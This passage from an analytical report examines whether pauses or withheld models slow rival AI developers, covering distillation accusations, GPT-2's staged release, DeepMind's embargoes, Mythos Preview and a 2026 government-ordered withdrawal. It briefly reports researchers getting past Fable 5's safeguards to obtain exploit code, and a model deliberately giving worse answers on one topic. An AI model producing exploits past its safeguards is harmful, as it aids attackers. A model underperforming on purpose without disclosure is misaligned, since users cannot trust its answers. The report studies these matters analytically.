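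Epoch AI doubts that such savings can fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A new method narrows the gap only if it helps the company with less compute more than the others, and the leaders can use published methods too. Companies with little compute have a strong reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some innovations, including the Transformer, bring larger gains in larger training runs. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it. If that took three months, the leader would have made further progress in the meantime.

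Lambert, by contrast, was surprised that the American companies' lead had not grown. Many observers had expected it to, given those companies' far greater resources, but in February 2026 he judged that it was holding steady at about six months. One possible reason he gives is that each further gain in performance requires multiplying the compute used, so even a very large spending advantage buys only a modest lead.

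If the leaders paused, the followers would keep their compute but would run out of new methods to borrow. Much of Kimi K2.5's apparent sevenfold saving could have come from methods borrowed from the leaders, but nobody has measured how much did.

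## Training on a rival model's outputs

Distillation may account for part of Kimi K2.5's apparent saving in compute. American developers and security agencies consider it a major reason that Chinese companies have kept up. Some people who train open models think it helps much less.

### Two meanings of distillation

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described distillation as a way to transfer what a large neural network has learned to a smaller one. The large network, called the teacher, assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the small network, called the student, learns to reproduce those probabilities.

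Suppose a teacher model completes the sentence "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 90 percent of the time, "Sydney" 9 percent and "Melbourne" 1 percent. A student model trained on all three probabilities learns that Sydney is a more plausible answer than Melbourne, which it couldn't learn from the word "Canberra" alone.

Hinton and his coauthors also softened the probabilities so that unlikely answers would count for more:

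probability of an answer = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all answers

The score is the network's raw output, and T, the temperature, is normally 1. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities in the example become about 70, 22 and 7 percent. The student trains at the same temperature to minimize the cross-entropy, −Σ p × ln(q), where p is the teacher's probability for each answer and q is the student's. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1.

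Most people now use "distillation" more loosely, to mean prompting a stronger model and training one's own model to predict the text of its answers. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calls this "synthetic data" and points out that the original method is impossible through a commercial service, which does not reveal the necessary probabilities. The service does sell text, so a rival needs only an account, some money and good prompts to use the looser method.

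The most useful text includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, and Lambert suspects that fear of distillation is also why Google began to hide Gemini's.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek tested distillation from its own reasoning model by training several smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 generated texts. Roughly three-quarters were worked solutions to reasoning problems. DeepSeek generated several solutions per problem and kept only correct ones. The texts averaged 5,355 tokens (words or pieces of words), for a total of about 4.3 billion.

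Accounts differ on which kind of distillation this was. According to a footnote by Epoch AI, the students had access to the teacher's probabilities. But the DeepSeek paper describes only ordinary fine-tuning on the generated texts, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) also classifies the method as training on text. An outsider with access to R1's written reasoning could therefore have done much the same thing.

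The students did worse as they got smaller, and much more so on some tests than on others:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
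| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

GPQA questions have four answer choices, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The smallest student was good at MATH-500 but did only a little better than guessing on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Someone who tested it only on MATH-500 would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability it had acquired.

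DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That version scored 55.0 percent on GPQA and 47.0 percent on AIME. The version that learned from the teacher scored about 7 points higher on GPQA and 26 points higher on AIME. This comparison is unusually informative about dependence because it estimates what the student could have achieved without the teacher.

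A developer with a larger model may have much less need for a teacher model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked examples of reasoning, and it scored 77.9 percent on AIME. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on a small Qwen mathematics model. That model was released before o1, so it could not have learned from a reasoning model's text on the internet. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

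### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter that Reuters described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

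| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba (April 22 to June 5, 2026) | Over 28.8 million | Agent tasks, software engineering |

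Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said that the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It attributed the campaigns to the three companies using internet addresses and other data attached to the requests. Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

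The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified these counts. Anthropic also has an interest, since it competes with the companies it accuses and used the episode to argue for export controls on chips. The evidence that the practice is common is stronger. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output.

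Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on Anthropic's letter. China's commerce ministry said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). At least one American developer has done so openly. Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The investment firm considers this lawful because Kimi K2.5 is an open model.

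The American developers have worked together against distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information about suspected attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) accepts distillation that a developer has authorized, but warns that people who copy a model can reproduce its abilities without its safety measures. Anthropic has also built systems to detect suspicious patterns of requests, tightened identity checks for some types of account, and started working to make Claude's answers less useful for training.

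In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six Chinese companies, called distillation the "critical core" of those companies' development, and recommended that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers.

Some of the agencies' details are hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out after the original R1. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 later, so the agencies may have meant those versions. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected Kimi K3.

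### How much text is 10 million exchanges?

Epoch AI estimated how much text MiniMax could have collected from Claude. It assumed 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each:

10,000,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000,000 tokens

That is 100 billion tokens, about 23 times as much as DeepSeek used for its R1 students. Using Anthropic's count of 13 million exchanges would raise the total to 130 billion. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together.

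The length of an exchange is a guess, and Claude may have written only a small part of each one, because a coding agent usually sends files and earlier parts of the conversation with each request. But even if only a tenth of the text was useful for training, MiniMax would have had 10 billion tokens to train on, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for its student models.

Lambert thought the amount of data MiniMax and Moonshot collected could meaningfully improve a model's later stages of training. For comparison, he had helped build a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens for the open model Olmo 3. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total only 1.5 billion tokens under Epoch AI's assumption, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. He also warned that training on text from some teacher models unexpectedly makes a student model worse.

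### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of broad capability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The models distilled from R1 reached their GPQA scores with several times less pretraining compute than they would otherwise have needed, and their MATH scores with at least a hundred times less. Epoch AI distrusts these results because the saving differs so much between the two tests.

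Epoch AI therefore also looked at models tested on a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's effect. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. However, mini models often do worse on tests that rely heavily on factual knowledge.

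In the earlier rough calculation, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute was about 11 months behind. If distillation cut the compute it needed to a third, it would be about six months behind. A six-month gap is within the range measured in 2026, though distillation is only one possible reason for the measured gaps.

Experiments suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the model being trained and on the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of elementary mathematics problems, rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. On the harder MATH problems, its score rose from 1 percent to between 12 and 16 percent, but training on only the questions and answers raised it to 11 percent. The very low initial scores suggest that some of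 the improvement came from learning how to present an answer.

A student that is already capable may gain almost nothing. *DistillGuard* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on text from a newer one with 14 billion. The student's score on MATH-500 went from 68.4 to 67.8 percent. Training it on the teacher's answers without the reasoning lowered its score to 31.4 percent. Hiding a model's reasoning could therefore offer real protection, although *Distillation Game* found that even summaries of the reasoning helped its student.

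All these students are tiny compared with frontier models. The experiments also measure test scores, not how many months of research a company saves.

### The training a follower must still do

Reinforcement learning limits what a developer can gain from a rival model's outputs, because the rival's answers cannot replace attempts at a problem by the model being trained. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes up most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so a developer that trains on a rival's outputs must still supply that compute itself.

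*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026), by a researcher at the AI developer Zyphra, argues that cutting Chinese companies off from rival models' outputs would not seriously hamper them. Beren says that text from another model mostly gives a model its first successes at a new kind of problem, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. He thinks the hard part is building varied tasks and reliable ways to check the answers. Chinese companies could also pay human experts to write examples, as American ones do, but using a model is much cheaper. Zyphra trains on other models' text, so Beren has direct experience with the method and an interest in keeping it available.

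A rival's model can still help with reinforcement learning by inventing tasks or grading attempts. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader. Lambert doubts that this made much difference, because the number of exchanges was small, graders are unreliable, and the strongest models cost too much to use at the scale reinforcement learning requires.

But grading may not always require many exchanges. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model on its own answers, with other models writing the grading criteria and checking the results. It matched the best AIME score they achieved by training with the teacher model's probabilities, using about 1,600 samples instead of 15,400. They estimated that using the other models cost about $1,500. Keeping a model's probabilities secret may therefore protect its developer less than expected.

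Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers do more reinforcement learning. He still expects it to help a company entering a new field, such as research-level physics, where the American models are far ahead. Training on a rival's text could save a company months in one field and hardly any time in others.

### What happened when access became harder

By November 2026, the developers' safeguards against distillation seemed to have delayed at least one Chinese model. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but did not. One person familiar with the matter said the increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason.

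This is the most direct evidence that a follower slows down when it loses access to a rival's outputs, but it comes from one anonymous source and includes no separate figure for the effect of the safeguards. New US restrictions on using chips in overseas data centers could also delay the release until 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, but that forecast is about chips, not distillation. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week as the article.

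Interconnected's blog post *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback if Chinese companies permanently lose the ability to train on rival models' outputs. Independent companies would suffer most, since large ones such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products. If so, losing access to a rival's outputs would cause a one-time delay of some months for a follower without permanently slowing its progress.

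### Pausing training while selling the current model

A developer that never releases a model prevents rivals from training on the model's answers, unless someone leaks them. Releasing the model three months later delays such training by about three months if followers start collecting answers within a day of release, as MiniMax allegedly did.

A developer that withholds only its best model still leaves its other models open to distillation. Anthropic warned in its June letter that distillation would help China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview. It had given that model to very few organizations, so Alibaba's alleged accounts presumably used other Claude models. Lambert observes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so withholding it might hinder followers less than expected.

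If a developer pauses training but keeps selling its current model, rivals can still train on that model's outputs. Suppose company B is six months behind company A and would be 11 months behind without the outputs of A's models. If A pauses but keeps selling, B can reach A's current level in about six months. If A also takes its models off the market on the first day of the pause, B will need between six and 11 months, depending on how much output it has already collected.

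That extra delay could disappear if B can train on another model's outputs. A follower that lost access to Claude, for example, could collect answers from GPT. Followers would lose much only if all the leading developers restricted access, which is one reason those developers share information about suspected copying.

Distillation probably matters less at the frontier. OpenAI and Google are too close to Anthropic's level to gain much from imitating Claude, except in areas where Claude is clearly better. A student model can overtake its teacher only with further training. Lambert's example is a Claude Sonnet model that overtook the larger Opus line after Anthropic trained it partly on Opus outputs.

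Rivals would keep the answers they already have if a developer took its model off the market. They can also buy recorded conversations from third parties, which developers find hard to prevent, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, Thinking Machines may have learned something from Claude without sending Anthropic a prompt.

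## What withholding research or a finished model achieves

Withholding a finished model can delay the public and rival developers by very different amounts, because rivals can still build their own. Suppose company A finishes a model in January and releases it in July. If company B was going to release a similar model in March anyway, the public waits two extra months and B is not delayed. If B needed to study A's model before it could make its own, B could be delayed by six months, and the public would wait until July.

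Four cases since 2019 give some idea of these delays. In three, a developer chose to hold something back, and in the fourth the US government made Anthropic take two models off the market. Estimating the effect in each case requires a judgment about what would have happened otherwise.

### OpenAI's GPT-2

In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on February 14 of that year, the company announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It released only a much smaller version because it feared misuse, such as fake news, impersonation in emails and automated abuse on social media. It then released larger versions in stages over nine months, while other groups built similar models:

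| 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI present Grover, a similar model, but keep its large versions private |
| August | 774 million | Nvidia trains a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters; two students publish a full-size copy of GPT-2 |
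| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | |

OpenAI had published a paper on the method, so outsiders knew the model's design, its size and roughly where its training text came from, but not exactly how OpenAI had cleaned the text. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling copied the model without that information. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, chose their own filters, and adapted Grover's code. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it. Their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried.

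The students published their model in late August, a little over six months after OpenAI's announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2. Other groups could have published sooner. Earlier that month, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had publicly released a full-size version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) mentions Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

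OpenAI's example therefore seems to have persuaded some other groups to hold back too, which prolonged the delay before public release. But only one group had to publish its model to end that delay. If six groups each independently had a one-in-five chance of publishing, the chance that all six would keep their models private would be only 26 percent.

There is little sign that OpenAI's decision slowed rival research. Nvidia trained a model more than five times as large as GPT-2 within about six months. It had the published method and plenty of computing power, so having GPT-2's parameters in February would probably have saved it little time. Researchers who could not afford to train such a model lost the most.

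It is harder to judge whether the delay prevented harm. OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no sign that they had built anything. It still had no strong evidence of misuse in November, although the students' copy had been available for over two months. An earlier release might therefore also have done little damage. But two months is a short time, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

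Releasing GPT-2 in stages did give OpenAI time to learn about the risk. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI treated the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model.

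### DeepMind's publication rules

Google DeepMind embargoes some generative AI papers for six months, while the products built on that research stay on sale. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the embargo covers papers the company considers "strategic", and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer papers today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that staff are not allowed to publish papers that reveal secrets about Gemini, Google's main AI model.

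An embargo and a ban affect rivals differently. Suppose DeepMind produces one useful paper a month. If it introduces a six-month embargo, rivals receive nothing for six months, then one paper a month again, each six months old. They fall behind by at most six months, and their pace then recovers. A ban on publishing the most useful papers would slow them for as long as it lasted, unless they made the same discoveries themselves or learned of them from people who left DeepMind.

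Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI later used it for GPT-2. A six-month embargo would have delayed OpenAI's use of it by six months at most. If Google had never published it, OpenAI might have lost years, or less if another group had soon invented something similar.

No public evidence shows that DeepMind's rules have slowed its rivals. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were slightly ahead of Google's in late October 2026, but they might have been further ahead if DeepMind had published more. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European startup, predicted that the rules would stifle innovation (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025).

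A better test would be to check whether rivals began using the techniques in DeepMind's delayed papers before or after those papers were published. Outsiders can't do this without a list of the papers, and rivals rarely disclose their methods.

DeepMind has also changed what its researchers work on, which makes the effect of the rules harder to isolate. In the year to July 2026, it reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Fewer papers on a subject could mean that DeepMind is withholding results or that fewer of its researchers are studying that subject.

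### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, the company announced that it would give the model to selected organizations so that they could repair important software before others had similar tools. Access widened over the following months, with one interruption:

| 2026 | Who could use the models |
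|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations get Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more |
| June 9 | The public gets Fable 5; some partners get Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| June 12 | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for some American organizations |
| July 1 | The public gets Fable 5 back |
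| October 6 | Security professionals can apply for Mythos models under a wider program |

Google was among the first partners, so at least one frontier rival could use the model from the start. Anthropic provided it for defensive security work, and there is no public evidence that Google used it for anything else.

Most people waited nine weeks, from April 7 to June 9, for a model of about the same general ability. Anthropic made the public version safer with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests related to hacking but also block many harmless ones. The public still had to wait for the model's hacking abilities, because only vetted users could get it without those restrictions.

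Outsiders learned a great deal about Mythos Preview without using it. Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

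OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched an early version of Mythos Preview in AISI's April tests. Anthropic's partners had received a stronger version on April 7, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI estimates that the partners' version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. If OpenAI's models had stayed three months ahead, OpenAI would have matched Mythos Preview in about August, four months after it was announced. A developer exactly on the trend would have matched it in November.

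OpenAI had probably passed Mythos Preview by November. Mythos Preview had scored 29 percent on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a score of 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, almost the same as the 61.7 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that each company's scores come from different tasks, although the benchmark's maker told Epoch AI in June that the scores were comparable. Anthropic had meanwhile improved its own model, and Mythos 5.2 scored 76 percent.

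OpenAI would probably have caught up with Mythos Preview at around the same time even if Anthropic had released the model in April, because it was already close enough to gain little from imitating it. A release would have helped less advanced developers more. Z.ai, which still trailed Mythos Preview in October, might have been closer if it could have trained on the model's answers.

### What the head start was worth

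By late May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to the company's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model found 6,202 possible flaws that it rated as serious. Security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious.

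Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Maintainers of open-source projects had fixed 75 (14 percent) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they could not keep up. By convention, whoever finds a flaw usually waits 90 days before publishing it, so maintainers who received a report on April 7 would have had until early July to fix the flaw, but GPT-5.5 came out well before then.

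Some of these flaws would have come to light without Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so some of the increase may have come from greater spending on the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program whose maintainers had already tried other AI tools. But Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

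The head start would have been worth more if other developers had also waited, but Anthropic's decision to wait could not stop them from building or releasing similar models. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

### What an announcement gives away

An announcement can help rivals even if it contains no technical details, because a project is less risky once someone else has succeeded. A company that cares only about the expected return will start a project if:

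payoff from success > cost ÷ probability of success

Suppose a rival is considering a $100 million training project that it thinks has a 20 percent chance of working. The project is worth trying only if success would bring in more than $500 million. If another company's announcement raises the rival's estimate to 80 percent, success would only need to bring in more than $125 million.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also attributed the model's hacking ability to general strength in coding and reasoning, so a rival could reasonably conclude that it did not need a special technique for hacking. Rivals could use the published test scores as a target. They could also roughly estimate how much the model cost to run from its price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, though companies can set prices well above their costs.

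A developer can avoid giving rivals this information by keeping a model completely secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 before its release. But then it can't warn the people who need to prepare for the model. Anthropic could have told its 50 partners in confidence, but they probably wouldn't have kept the secret for long, and the thousands of other organizations that needed to improve their security would have had no warning.

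Anthropic announced many unrepaired flaws without disclosing their details by publishing a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash is a short code, computed here from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company knew about the flaw in April. A developer could record the date of a research result in the same way, although announcing that it had a result would still encourage rivals.

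### The withdrawal of June 2026

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

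The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. If the finding is right, attackers could get most of what the withdrawal denied them from other models, at least for the abilities in Amazon's report.

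It did take a leading model away from ordinary customers for almost three weeks. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) examined what those customers used instead, with data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Anthropic's share of the text sent to models fell from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6 percent two weeks later. Z.ai's share rose from zero to 6.7 percent, and the article concludes that Z.ai took most of the share Anthropic lost.

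The same data support a weaker conclusion. Anthropic's share had been only 19.1 percent in the week before Fable 5 came out, and its traffic at the end of June was still about a fifth higher than in that week. Z.ai's older GLM-5.1 model was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day, or between 1 and 2 percent of the total. Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5.2, four days after the order, which was too soon to be a response to the withdrawal, and the new model would probably have attracted customers anyway. OpenRouter is also a poor guide to the whole market, since OpenAI's share there was below 5 percent.

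There is no sign that the withdrawal changed the pace of anyone's research. It lasted only three weeks, while a large training run can take months, and rivals had already had three days to try Fable 5 and collect its answers. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, so customers could not simply switch to the newest model from Anthropic's main competitor.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. A developer that withholds a model voluntarily can let all its researchers keep using it, but Anthropic could not. The order may therefore have slowed Anthropic's own research slightly, although its older models remained available.

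The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding, so the version the public got back was somewhat less useful than the original.

### How secrecy can widen a lead

A developer that keeps its best model to itself can use it to do research faster than its rivals. If the model sped up research by 20 percent, nine weeks of exclusive use would give the developer almost two extra weeks of progress. If the developer sold access, rivals would get some of the same benefit. But not selling the model means giving up revenue, which may leave the developer with less money for computing power.

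A developer can preserve some of this advantage by restricting a model it releases. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that when Fable 5 first came out, it gave deliberately worse answers to questions about building powerful AI models. Such a restriction makes the model less useful to rival developers, but it can also hinder safety researchers, who often need to train models for their experiments.

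### What outside safety researchers lose

Vanya Cohen, one of the students who copied GPT-2, argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that language models were the best tools available for recognizing text written by similar models (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). OpenAI's later tests partly supported this argument. Detectors trained on the larger models' text were better at identifying machine-written text, but OpenAI still considered them too inaccurate to use alone.

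Safety researchers can also lose access to information about models that are already on sale. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments by delaying its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Such a report can help outsiders check a company's claims about its model.

Developers can avoid part of this drawback by sharing safety work selectively. In May 2019 OpenAI released sample texts from all four versions of GPT-2, including the two it was still withholding, so that others could train programs to detect such text without the full model. OpenAI also gave four universities and research institutes access to the larger models under agreements that ruled out commercial use. One of them, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

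Rival companies can share safety findings too. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate the severity of methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. A company that learns about such a method from a competitor can protect its own model without learning how the competitor trained theirs. Safety is harder to separate from capability in research that improves both, such as better ways to get models to follow instructions.

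Selective sharing also gives a developer power over its critics. A researcher who depends on the developer for access may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board that would decide who gets early access to a model, so that outside testers would not have to fear losing access. Anthropic suggested in April 2026 that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but Anthropic chose the first partners itself.

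The kind of access matters as much as who gets it. Some of OpenAI's partners received GPT-2 itself, while others could only generate text with it. Researchers who see only a model's answers can test whether it behaves dangerously, but they usually can't examine its parameters to find out why.

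## Models of one developer slowing down

A short formula gives a first estimate of how far a unilateral pause sets back the frontier. It is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose company A is g months ahead of its closest rival, company B, and pauses training for P months. B continues at its normal speed until it draws level, because A's earlier work still gives it enough to learn from. From then on, B loses a fraction s of its normal progress, where s is the dependence share. B also gains a fraction m from staff, customers and computing power that move to it from A. The delay to the frontier, in months, is:

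- P, if P ≤ g
- g + (s − m) × (P − g), if P > g

Suppose A has a three-month lead and pauses for six months, the dependence share is 30 percent, and nothing moves to B. B needs three months to catch up, and the frontier does not advance during that time. In the other three months, B makes only 70 percent of its normal progress, which adds 0.9 months of delay. The total delay is 3.9 months.

| Pause (P) | A's lead (g) | Dependence share (s) | B's gain from A (m) | Delay to the frontier | B's lead at the end |
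|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 0.3 | 0 | 3.9 months | 2.1 months |
| 6 months | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 months | 7.2 months |

B takes the lead once the pause has lasted as long as A's original lead. After that, a longer pause mostly benefits B. In the last row, each month of pause after the third delays the frontier by 0.2 months but adds 0.8 months to B's lead.

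A pause can even bring the frontier forward if B gains more from A's departing staff and customers than it loses by having fewer of A's ideas to borrow. With a one-month lead, a dependence share of 0.1 and a gain of 0.3, a 12-month pause would bring the frontier forward by 1.2 months.

The result also depends on how long B can keep drawing on A's earlier work. In the earlier example, a six-month pause by a company two months ahead delayed the frontier by 3.8 months, because B slowed down on the first day. With the same numbers, the formula gives 3.2 months.

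The formula has no third developer that could replace A as a source of ideas. It covers only the pause, although B might go without A's contributions for longer if A restarts from behind. The right value of g is hard to estimate because published capability gaps compare released models. The formula also assumes that B slows down all at once, that growing compute doesn't help A catch up later, and that B doesn't change its plans when A stops. Economists have built models that relax each of these assumptions.

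### A follower that runs out of ideas to borrow

A follower would more plausibly slow down gradually as it used up what the leader had already discovered. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower's speed has two parts:

speed = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the fraction of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by borrowing. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less to borrow. If the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, it draws level after:

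catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where u is the ratio of borrowing to own research on the day the leader stops.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and keeps pace with the leader, with 20 percent of its progress coming from its own research and 80 percent from borrowing. When the leader stops, the follower is still moving at its normal speed. It slows to 60 percent of that speed when it has closed half the gap, and to just over 20 percent just before it catches up. Here u is 4 and δ is 0.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.13, so catching up takes 12 months.

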